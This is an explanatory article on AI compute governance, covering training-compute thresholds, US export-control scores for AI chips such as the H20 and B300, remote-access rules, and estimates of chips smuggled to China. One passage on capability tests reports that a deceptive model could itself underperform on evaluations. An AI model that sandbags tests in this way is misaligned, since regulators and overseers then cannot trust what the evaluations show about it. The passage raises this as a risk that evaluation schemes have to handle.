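Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, used 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. It scored 65.9 on the benchmark index used in the *Catch-Up* post. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released 14 months earlier, used ten times as much compute and scored below 30. Only Llama, the weaker model, exceeds the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold, but only after someone notices it.

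The threshold may still work if it is meant to find models with abilities that nobody has seen before. Epoch AI expected in 2025 that the most advanced capabilities would continue to come from the developers who spend the most on compute. That is plausible because those developers can use efficient methods too, and the experiments on LSTMs and transformers suggest that these methods help large training runs more. But if a government chose 10^25 because models of that period could already help someone cause serious harm, the threshold will miss more dangerous models each year, as developers reach the same abilities with less compute.

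Evidence about the leading models is limited, mainly because companies often don't disclose how much compute they used to train them. The *International AI Safety Report* for 2026 estimates that training compute for the largest models is growing about 5× a year. Epoch AI, also writing in 2026, says that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. If that continued, total training compute would become a less reliable indicator of how a model compares with the best.

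### Effective compute, regular revision and capability tests

One remedy is to give some operations more weight than others. In the earlier example, counting each reinforcement learning operation five times would raise the second model's total from 9.6 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^25 and leave the first model's unchanged. But nobody knows whether the right weight is 5 or 50, and it probably varies with the quality of the base model. A developer could also shift its compute to the operations with the lowest weight.

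Effective compute is a more general correction:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain over a reference model

A model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, using methods nine times as efficient as the reference, would have an effective compute of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. But the efficiency gain is hard to estimate. If a regulator applied an average yearly rate, Epoch AI's interval of 2× to 50× would put the gain over two years between 4× and 2,500×, a range far wider than the gap between the European and Californian thresholds. The regulator could instead measure the gain for each model by testing it, but the result would be only as good as the test and would come too late to govern how the developer trains the model. Heim and Koessler think effective compute is useful inside companies, which know their own methods, but advise regulators not to use it yet.

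Regular revision is simpler, but a regulator could have good reasons to move the threshold in either direction. It would have to divide the threshold by perhaps 3 each year to keep selecting models of the same capability as algorithms improve, or multiply it by about 5 each year to keep selecting only the leading models as their compute grows. After two years, a threshold of 10^25 would fall to 1.1 × 10^24 under the first policy or rise to 2.5 × 10^26 under the second, which is 225 times as high.

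Lowering the threshold would bring in many small developers, and even a fixed threshold will cover more and more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10^26. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. That would keep the Commission's workload manageable, but models like DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would fall even further below the threshold. Epoch AI considers periodic updates a reasonable response to progress in pre-training alone, but probably not to developers continually adding new stages to training.

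Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a relative one. Regulators would examine the top 5% to 10% of each year's models, ranked on an index that combined compute with other measures of risk. This would give regulators a steady workload, but developers would not know before training whether their models would rank high enough to be examined. Including many minor models in the ranking would also enlarge the group that regulators had to examine.

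Capability tests come closest to measuring what regulators want to know. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI by performance, as systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. This definition adjusts as algorithms improve, but it covers very few systems if progress slows, because last year's best score is then close to this year's.

Tests are also easier to manipulate than compute. Heim and Koessler warn that small changes in a question's wording can alter a model's answers, and that failing to find an ability does not prove it is absent. They also warn that a developer could deliberately make a model underperform, or that a deceptive model could even do so itself. Tests also come too late for duties that should apply before training, such as protecting the model from theft.

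For these reasons, Heim and Koessler would use compute first and tests second. That order misses any capable model below the compute threshold. Cheap public benchmarks could catch some of these models after release, since anyone with access can run them. To hide a released model's ability, a developer would have to accept poor public scores, which few companies trying to attract customers would want. A model kept for the developer's own use would be much easier to hide.

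## Scoring chips for export control

A government can control who gets AI chips without measuring any model. The United States has restricted sales of powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, and sellers need to know before shipping which chips the rules cover. Chips differ in speed, memory, size and the number formats they handle, so those rules give each one a score based on its published specifications. The score is hard to falsify because anyone with the chip can test it. But two chips with the same score may be good at different things, and a manufacturer can design a chip to score just below a limit.

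### Total processing performance

The main definitions come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The Bureau is the office of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports with possible military uses. Its main score is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

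A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The factor of two counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Training and inference consist mostly of this operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers being multiplied. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can usually process twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit ones in the same time, so multiplying speed by bit length often gives the same score for both.

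The H100's 16-bit speed of about 989 trillion operations per second already counts multiplication and addition separately, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. At 8 bits the chip performs 1,979 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, the figure in a National Law Review article (2026). If a chip's score varies with bit length, the highest score counts. The speeds must be for ordinary calculations, not the doubled figures Nvidia also advertises, which a chip reaches only by skipping zeros.

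The second score is performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of about 19.4. Density matters because a buyer can connect many small chips to do the work of a large one. If Nvidia cut the H100 design into four, each piece would have a TPP of 3,958, below the main limit of 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4. The 2023 rule covers such pieces because it combines the two scores:

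| Treatment | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Strict | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lighter | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lighter | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Under the 2023 rule, a seller of data-centre chips in the strict tier needed a licence for China, which the Bureau would refuse by default. For the lighter tier, the seller could notify the Bureau and wait 25 days to see whether it objected. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming chips, were exempt from both tiers if their TPP was below 4,800. In principle, a designer could also avoid both tiers by splitting the H100 into ten chips with a TPP of only 1,583 each, but the buyer would then have to connect ten times as many chips.

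### From the A800 to the H20

The Bureau's first rule, in October 2022, had no density test. It covered only chips with both a score of at least 4,800, calculated much like TPP, and an interconnect bandwidth of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Interconnect bandwidth is the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, which matters most in large training runs. Nvidia's A100, then its leading chip in wide use, scored 4,992 and had a bandwidth of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

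Because a chip was restricted only if it reached both limits, Nvidia could keep its chips' arithmetic speed and slow the connections between them. It sold China the A800, a version of the A100, and the H800, a version of the much faster H100, both with a connection bandwidth of about 400 gigabytes per second. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year before the Bureau restricted them, and describes both chips as barely downgraded.

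The wording of the 2022 rule was also ambiguous, and the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that companies had found several ways to calculate the score. For example, counting a multiply-accumulate as one operation instead of two would halve the result. The 2023 rule specified how to calculate the score and named it TPP.

The same rule replaced the interconnect test with one for performance density. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) lists this change first among its main points. Slowing a chip's connections no longer exempted it, and the A800 and H800 both fell into the strict tier on TPP alone. The Bureau also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, to stop buyers there from sending chips on to China.

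Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed and a TPP of 2,368. If its area is the same as the H100's, its density is about 2.9. The lighter tier of controls covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400, or at least 1,600 if their density was 3.2 or more. On that estimate, the H20 fell just below both the 2,400 TPP threshold and the 3.2 density threshold. Householders in eighteenth-century Ludlow similarly kept to nine windows to stay below a tax threshold.

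The rule did not limit memory bandwidth, which is how fast a chip reads data from its memory. Nvidia gave the H20 about 4.0 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that they made up roughly 13% of Nvidia's revenue from AI chips and servers over that period.

In April 2025 the American government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's filing to investors, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government thus returned to the kind of specification it had dropped in 2023. Later in 2025 it announced that it would approve H20 sales, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

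### Why the H20 is better at answering than at training

A model's parameters sit in memory next to the processor. To produce each token of an answer, the chip has to read every parameter the model uses and then perform about two operations with it. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters, stored as 8-bit numbers that take up 70 gigabytes. At the chips' rated speeds, one token takes:

| | H100 | H20 |
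|---|---|---|
| Reading the parameters | 20.9 milliseconds | 17.5 milliseconds |
| Arithmetic | 0.07 milliseconds | 0.47 milliseconds |

When producing a single answer, the H20 and H100 both spend nearly all their time reading data from memory, so it hardly matters that the H20's arithmetic takes almost seven times as long. The H20 still finishes about 20% faster.

The H20's advantage shrinks when a chip answers many people at once, because the chip can read the parameters once for all of them but must do more arithmetic for each additional answer. In this example, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 45 simultaneous answers. The real figure could be higher, because the chip must also read stored data about each conversation, which again favours fast memory.

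In training, the chip processes thousands of tokens each time it reads the parameters, so arithmetic takes most of the time. If both chips ran at the same share of their top speed, the H20 would take nearly seven times as long as the H100 to train a model. Reinforcement learning involves both generation and training, because the model has to generate many answers before it can learn from them.

The H20's TPP, 15% of the H100's, is therefore a fair measure of its power for pre-training but badly understates its power for inference. ChinaTalk judges it arguably more powerful than the H100 at serving answers. TPP also misses the improvement in the H200, an upgraded H100 with the same TPP but a memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second, over 40% more.

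### Conditions for selling the H200

A rule in the Federal Register (2026), effective 15 January, added a limit on memory bandwidth. The Bureau now reviews applications to export chips to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal, if the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, as does AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of 20,919 and a bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes per second.

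The TPP limit is less than half a per cent above the MI325X's score, so the Bureau probably set it with that chip in mind. Chips also qualify only if they were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Nvidia therefore cannot respond as it did in 2022 and 2023, by designing a new chip for China just below the limits.

A seller has to meet other conditions:

- An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips in the United States and confirm their specifications.
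- The total TPP of a product exported to China may not exceed half the total TPP of the same product shipped to American customers. Every chip of one model has the same TPP, so in practice this limits the number of chips.
- Sales to China must not delay American orders.
- The seller must describe how the buyer will screen its own customers, and list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

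The laboratory test makes a chip's specifications harder to falsify, but it can't show who will use the chip, so the Bureau relies on what buyers tell sellers about that. Meeting the conditions also doesn't guarantee a licence, and ChinaTalk described China's orders for the H200 and MI325X as in regulatory limbo.

### Limiting access to 12 million TPP

Chinese companies could also rent time on restricted chips in data centres abroad instead of importing them. The Bureau's rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies with headquarters in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The rule also counts companies whose ultimate parent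 has its headquarters in one of these places, such as a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore.

Aggregate TPP is the sum of the scores of all the chips involved:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

The 758th H100 therefore crosses the limit. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's rounded figure of 750.

At 40% of their 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would take nearly 13 months to perform 10^25 operations, the European threshold for systemic risk. They could perform the 3.8 × 10^24 operations that Epoch AI estimates were used to train DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp in about five months. A company could therefore rent slightly fewer chips and train a capable model without anyone needing a licence under the new limit. Because the limit applies to computing speed rather than total operations, a company could rent 700 H100s for a year without exceeding it,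 but not 800 for a week.

The National Law Review article compares the new limit with the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025 and the new rule formally repeals. The older rule would have let a customer import 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The new limit is less than half that, and it applies to what a data centre provides to restricted companies instead of what it buys.

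An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's chips between several buildings. The rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which are sites that pool resources or workloads, even if their only connection is digital. But a company that rented 700 H100s from each of five unconnected operators would apparently stay below the limit with each.

It is also unclear how the limit applies when one operator has several customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track the total for each group of related customers. Holland & Knight describes the limit as applying to restricted companies in general. If Katten's approach is right, ten unrelated Chinese companies could each rent 700 H100s from the same data centre without exceeding the limit.

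### What suppliers and operators have to know

Under American export law, a supplier has "knowledge" of a use if it is aware that the use is highly probable. Suppliers could once protect themselves by not asking, but the new rule makes that risky. They are expected to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the Bureau presumes that the supplier knew about the restricted use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

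According to Holland & Knight, the rule also applies if a customer from an unrestricted country trains AI models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. An operator therefore has to know who owns its customers and what they do with the chips.

A second article in the National Law Review (2026) describes operators' duties after the chips arrive. If a data centre starts providing more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies, it needs a licence for the change, even though the chips haven't moved. Operators that already provided that much had 90 days from the effective date to obtain a licence. Computing used only to recommend products or content, as online shops and social networks do, is exempt if the supplier files a report.

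The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips in them are not exports. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the chips' TPP, number and recipients each month. Malaysia separately plans to make data centres disclose their imports of AI chips.

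Reading a chip's TPP from its data sheet is much easier than finding out who owns the customer using it. A customer can hide its ownership behind other companies, and an operator that earns money from the customer has little reason to look hard. The threat of losing future supplies gives operators some reason to check, but the Bureau still gets most of its information from businesses that profit from the trade.

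### The B300 on two scales

Researchers who estimate how much computing power a country or company has often use H100-equivalents instead of TPP. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines the unit by 8-bit speed:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's 8-bit speed ÷ H100's 8-bit speed)

Epoch AI chose 8-bit speed because it believes companies now widely use 8-bit numbers to run and train models. The result usually agrees with TPP, because a chip's speed tends to double each time the bit length halves. Nvidia's B300 is an exception. According to Nvidia's specifications, it is no faster than the older B200 at 8 bits but 50% faster at 4 bits.

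| Chip | 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 4-bit speed | TPP | TPP relative to the H100 | H100-equivalents | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | – | 2,368 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 5,068 |
| H100 | 1,979 | – | 15,832 | 1 | 1 | 758 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 36,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 334 |
| B300 | 4,500 | 13,500 | 54,000 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 223 |

The B300's TPP at 8 bits is 4,500 × 8, or 36,000, the same as the B200's. At 4 bits it is 13,500 × 4, or 54,000. The rule uses the higher figure, so the B300 scores well above the B200 on TPP, although the two chips are equal in H100-equivalents.

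The right measure depends on the work. For a company that trains or runs models with 8-bit numbers, a B300 does the arithmetic of about 2.3 H100s, so TPP exaggerates its value. A company whose models work well with 4-bit numbers could get the speed of almost seven H100s, because the H100 runs 4-bit work no faster than 8-bit, and both measures would then be too low. In *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, written in late 2025, the Institute for Progress found no evidence that anyone had yet used these low-precision features at scale, though it thought some might in 2026.

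A customer who uses only 8-bit numbers reaches the 12 million limit with 223 B300s, which amount to 507 H100-equivalents. With B200s or H100s, the same customer could rent about 758 H100-equivalents. The gap in memory bandwidth is much larger with the H20. If H20s count towards the limit at all, a data centre could provide just over 5,000 of them without a licence, and their total memory bandwidth would be eight times that of 757 H100s.

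The way Nvidia packages the B300 can also affect whether a shipment needs a licence. Nvidia sells many B300s in racks of 72, called the GB300 NVL72. The National Law Review article multiplies the score of a separately sold B300 by 216 and gets about 11.7 million TPP for three racks, just below the limit. But according to Epoch AI, Nvidia rates the chips in these racks about 10% faster than those sold separately. On that rating, three racks have about 12.8 million TPP and would need a licence.

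Both measures use a chip's peak speed on paper rather than its speed in practice, which is why Epoch AI calls its own unit an imperfect proxy. For most comparisons between chips, though, choosing between TPP and H100-equivalents matters much less than leaving out memory bandwidth.

### Arguments over the remote-access rule

The argument for the rule is that a ban on buying chips achieves little if the same companies can rent them. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh reports an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. ChinaTalk estimates a higher share, about 1.03 million of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 0.6 to 1.8 million for the remote part. ChinaTalk had called for checks on cloud customers partly because nobody could measure this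 use properly, and the new rule should produce some of the missing records.

Some American lawmakers want to go further. The House has passed Representative Michael Lawler's bill to extend export controls to remote access, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. Senate bills would let Congress review licences for chip sales to China and would have the Commerce Department track the chips. China's foreign ministry called the new rule economic coercion and said it would disrupt global supply chains.

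Industry's immediate complaint is the cost of compliance. Holland & Knight expects a significant new burden on chip designers, exporters, cloud companies and data-centre operators. Companies also objected to the 2022 rule, telling the Bureau that smaller firms might refuse lawful sales because they could not tell what the rule allowed. In January 2025, Nvidia called the AI Diffusion Rule "unprecedented and misguided" (Semafor, *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence*, 2025) and argued that it would stifle competition and waste America's technological lead.

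The commercial objection is based on the claim that restrictions push customers towards Chinese chips. The Institute for Progress doubts this for direct sales to China, because Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, can't make enough chips to meet demand. American chips sold there would therefore add to China's computing power instead of replacing Chinese chips. The same reasoning should apply to rented chips, but it would weaken if Huawei's production caught up with demand.

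Lawyers have criticised a separate part of the rule, in which the Bureau reinterprets its earlier restrictions. Since 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. The Bureau now says that this requirement always covered chips in a foreign data centre if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of the computing power. This reading has no 12 million TPP minimum, and the Bureau advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves. The National Law Review article objects that the 2023 rule did not expressly say any of this, and that companies had built data centres believing that renting was legal.

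The 2023 text gives the critics some support. The Bureau of Industry and Security said then that it wanted to stop Chinese companies from training models through servers abroad, which fits its present reading. But its example was a Chinese cloud company with its own data centre in another country, not a foreign operator with Chinese customers. In the same document, it asked cloud companies what further regulations it should adopt, including checks on their customers. Lawler also told Congress that the existing controls did not apply to remote access, so at least one lawmaker who wanted stricter rules read the existing ones as the companies did.

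## Estimating how many AI chips were diverted to China

A licence rule can stop Nvidia from shipping an H100 to Shanghai, but a buyer in Singapore or Malaysia may still send one there. Diversion is the movement of legally exported chips to a buyer or country that is not allowed to receive them. Nobody has a direct count of the chips that reached China this way, because the people who know how many were sent could go to prison for their involvement.

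Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power, the low end about a fifth, and the high end more than half. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

A smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a user in China, usually through a dealer. Epoch AI estimated the flow at both points and combined the results.

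### Chips leaving legal channels

For the first estimate, Epoch AI listed allegations of diversion in 2024 and 2025 from indictments and press investigations, leaving out attempts that had clearly failed. The twelve cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two account for 252,000. In the largest, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. In the indictment, the prosecutors explicitly place only $510 million worth in China, though they say most of the front company's orders went there. The second case is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that seemed to have 50,000 fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported.

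Some of the allegations may be false, and some smuggling has surely escaped notice, so Epoch AI adjusts the total in both directions:

smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

For Supermicro, Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion reached China. For Megaspeed it allows anything from none of the missing chips to all of them. It then cuts the whole list by about a fifth for inaccurate reporting. With the middle of each range, the 282,000 H100-equivalents shrink to about 153,000. The detection rate then has these effects:

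| Share of smuggling detected | If every allegation is true | After the discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

The last column simplifies Epoch AI's method, which repeatedly drew random values for all the uncertain numbers. Its results are still close to the published ones for this route, which have a median of about 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the width of that interval therefore comes from uncertainty about the detection rate. Epoch AI puts this rate at 25%, with a range of 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote.

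The 25% rests partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which Epoch AI cites detection rates of 25% and 33%. Epoch AI considers these better guides than drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover his earlier shipments. That seems reasonable for a company with years of invoices, but less so for a student carrying six chips. A tax office can audit a random sample of returns to find out what its ordinary checks miss, but Epoch AI had no such sample of chip buyers. Glen guessed that officers missed four or five illicit Scottish stills for each one they found, which implies a similar detection rate of about a fifth.

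If every allegation is true, a detection rate of 25% would also mean that another 846,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled undetected. That would take about seven more schemes the size of the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, or nearly 300 the size of the other ten. Seven more large schemes seems like a lot, since large ones are presumably easier to notice. But some may still be under investigation, as the Supermicro indictment came long after the Commerce Department put a hold on shipments to the company's customer.

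By November 2026 American prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. New prosecutions will not easily settle the rate of diversion, because a rise in their number could mean more smuggling or only that investigators have become better at finding it.

### Dealers in China

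Selling restricted American chips is not illegal within China, so dealers there advertise and reporters can count them. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 and the New York Times nearly 100. Epoch AI's second estimate starts from counts like these:

smuggled chips = number of dealers × chips sold per dealer ÷ share of chips that pass through dealers

For 2024, the estimate assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. For 2025, it widens the range to between 20 and 200 dealers, because fewer reporters had counted them. It also allows for much larger dealers between April and July 2025, when the United States had stopped sales of the H20 and the Financial Times reported that a single dealer had sold about $400 million worth of chips. It assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers, and scales up the result to include chips that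 companies import for themselves.

The estimate multiplies the number of dealers by the chips each one sold, so it is more uncertain than either number. With 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each, roughly the middle of both ranges, the total for 2024 is 120,000 chips. The two lower limits give about 8,000 and the two upper limits 1.8 million. Differences between dealers partly cancel out in the total, as they did for silver refiners, but an error in the average sales per dealer does not. Epoch AI therefore varies each dealer's sales separately and also raises or lowers all of them together.

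A dealer's advertisement is weaker evidence than a shipping record because several dealers can offer the same shipment or sell it to one another, and the method would then count the chips more than once. Epoch AI's median estimate for this route is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### How the two routes make one estimate

Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two distributions, giving more weight to diversion because indictments contain specific quantities. Yet the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale figure because both distributions have a long tail of high values, and averaging lets a high draw outweigh a low one. If one draw is 200,000 and the other is 2 million, their simple average is 1.1 million, although the number proportionally midway between them is about 630,000.

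Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are independent. Their evidence overlaps somewhat, since five small cases appear on both lists and some of the servers that the Financial Times found on sale may have come from the scheme in the Supermicro indictment. But the diversion estimate depends mostly on two large cases and a detection rate, while the resale estimate depends mostly on the number and size of dealers. The overlap is therefore probably less of a problem than the guesswork in each estimate.

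Epoch AI is also more confident in its text than in its numbers. It says the true total almost certainly exceeds 300,000, but its 90% interval begins at 290,000, which leaves about a 5% chance that the total is below that.

Two earlier estimates are fairly close to this one. Grunewald and Fist, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, estimated smuggling in 2024, and ChinaTalk added an estimate for 2025. The medians below come from Epoch AI's comparison.

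| | CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100-equivalents, both years | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The three research groups' estimates share inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024. Epoch AI's resale route takes its 2024 dealer numbers and most of its sales per dealer from CNAS. If CNAS had the wrong number of chips per dealer, all three estimates would be wrong in the same direction. Only the diversion route is largely separate, and it has the detection-rate problem.

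The estimates differ more in computing power than in number of chips, because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers brought in newer models. Its total is about 23% higher than the others' in chips and 47% higher in H100-equivalents. It estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up about half of the 2025 total, and one of these, the B200, counts as 2.3 H100s.

### China's server imports from Malaysia

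Mirror statistics can test for smuggling without a guess about how much of it is detected. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian customs figures for 2024–25. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Here, unlike in Fisman and Wei's study, the exporter has reason to hide the trade, and the exporting country reports the lower figure. If the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of AI servers with the same mix and prices as in the Supermicro case, it would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents, a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median. Some of these chips could also be counted in the alleged diversion cases, so the two figures can't simply be added.

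Freight and insurance can't explain the gap. If they added 6% to the value of Malaysia's recorded exports, they would account for less than $40 million of it. Shipping delays can't explain it either, because the gap equals about 20 months of China's imports of these servers, which averaged about $160 million a month.

Differences in product codes could explain more of the gap. If Malaysian customs recorded a server as a part or as some other kind of computer, the export would appear under another heading. Smugglers also misdeclare goods on purpose. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport seized 30 servers with advanced AI chips, worth about $12.2 million and declared as electric components, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). The gap in the server figures would be the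 same whether the different code was an honest choice or a false declaration.

The best innocent explanation is legal re-export. If a Malaysian factory sent ordinary servers to Hong Kong and a trader there sold them on to China, Malaysia could record an export to Hong Kong while China, which records imports by country of origin, recorded an import from Malaysia. Malaysia makes servers in large numbers. TrendForce (2025) reports that the Taiwanese company Wiwynn has assembled server racks in the state of Johor since 2023, and that Supermicro's new plant there can produce up to 5,000 racks a month. At a hypothetical price of $100,000 a rack, the missing $3.2 billion would equal six to seven months of that plant's maximum output.

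The origin rule also complicates the smuggling explanation. An importer who honestly declared a Taiwanese server that had passed through Malaysia would name Taiwan as its origin, so the server would not appear among China's imports from Malaysia. Diverted servers can explain the gap only if Malaysian factories built them or importers wrongly named Malaysia as their origin.

Malaysia was certainly importing enough hardware to be a source of diverted chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems there in March 2025 alone, up from $0.4 billion a year earlier. But the data centres being built in Malaysia would need the same equipment.

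Two further comparisons would help separate these explanations. If the servers travelled legally through Hong Kong or Singapore, Malaysia's recorded exports to those places should be large enough to include them. AI servers also cost far more per kilogram than ordinary ones, so an unusually high value per kilogram in China's import records would point to AI chips. Without such evidence, the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling but could also include much legal trade.

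### Individual shipments

C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, looked for restricted chips in individual trade records instead of national totals. It identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, often as small items in much larger contracts.

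According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, several valuable shipments had no recorded weight, freight or insurance, and their declared values were suspiciously round. One Hong Kong company handled $8.7 million worth of chips on a single day in March 2025, shortly before the United States tightened its controls. That day accounts for about two-thirds of the $13.4 million, so the pattern depends heavily on one importer.

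These records are stronger evidence than a gap in national statistics because they name the chip and the route, but they are a poor guide to volume. The $13.4 million is less than half a per cent of the gap in the server trade. C4ADS says its totals almost certainly understate the true amount, since it counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly. That method would miss servers that a smuggler labelled as electric components.

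### The stock check at Megaspeed

Bloomberg's figures for Megaspeed, as quoted by Epoch AI, allow a simple stock check. From 2023 to November 2025, the company imported at least 136,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI. Nvidia catalogued servers and racks at the company's sites that held the equivalent of about 86,000. The difference is 50,000 chips, or 37% of the imports.

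Nuclear inspectors would call this difference "material unaccounted for". Chips can be counted individually, like sealed fuel assemblies, so the difference needs an explanation, though not necessarily a criminal one. The missing chips could have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia did not visit. Megaspeed's chips went to Indonesia as well as Malaysia, according to IBTimes Australia's *How Megaspeed Allegedly Moved Nvidia Chips Through Singapore and Malaysia*. The company could also have sold some legally to a third party. But 50,000 is a lot of chips to keep in storage, especially when each could be rented out.

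Megaspeed denies moving chips illegally to China. In December 2025 it said that American officials, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected its sites several times and found no evidence of a violation, according to Journal du Net's *Ce que l'on sait de Megaspeed et sa fondatrice Alice Huang*. ETV Bharat's *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left In 2025 As Company Conducts Internal Probe* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the company announced an internal investigation by outside lawyers and said that media claims lacked verifiable evidence, but did not address specific allegations. The company also said it had hired an American law firm to count its GPUs, according to Mohan's *Chinese Firm Founded by Alice Huang Acquired Smuggled Nvidia Chips*. A published count that included the GPUs' locations would be better evidence than any statement about compliance.

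The allegations remain unproven. The US Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia put the company on a "no sell" list in June 2025. Khaleej Times' *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports following Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Singapore's authorities investigated possible false declarations about server purchases but found too little evidence that the company's former chief executive had committed a crime.

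Even a perfect stock check would show where the chips are but not who uses them. The New York Times reported that nearly $2 billion worth of Megaspeed's chips were in Malaysian and Indonesian data centres that appeared to serve Chinese customers remotely. Those chips would pass a stock check, and until November 2026 the companies involved generally understood such remote rentals to be legal.

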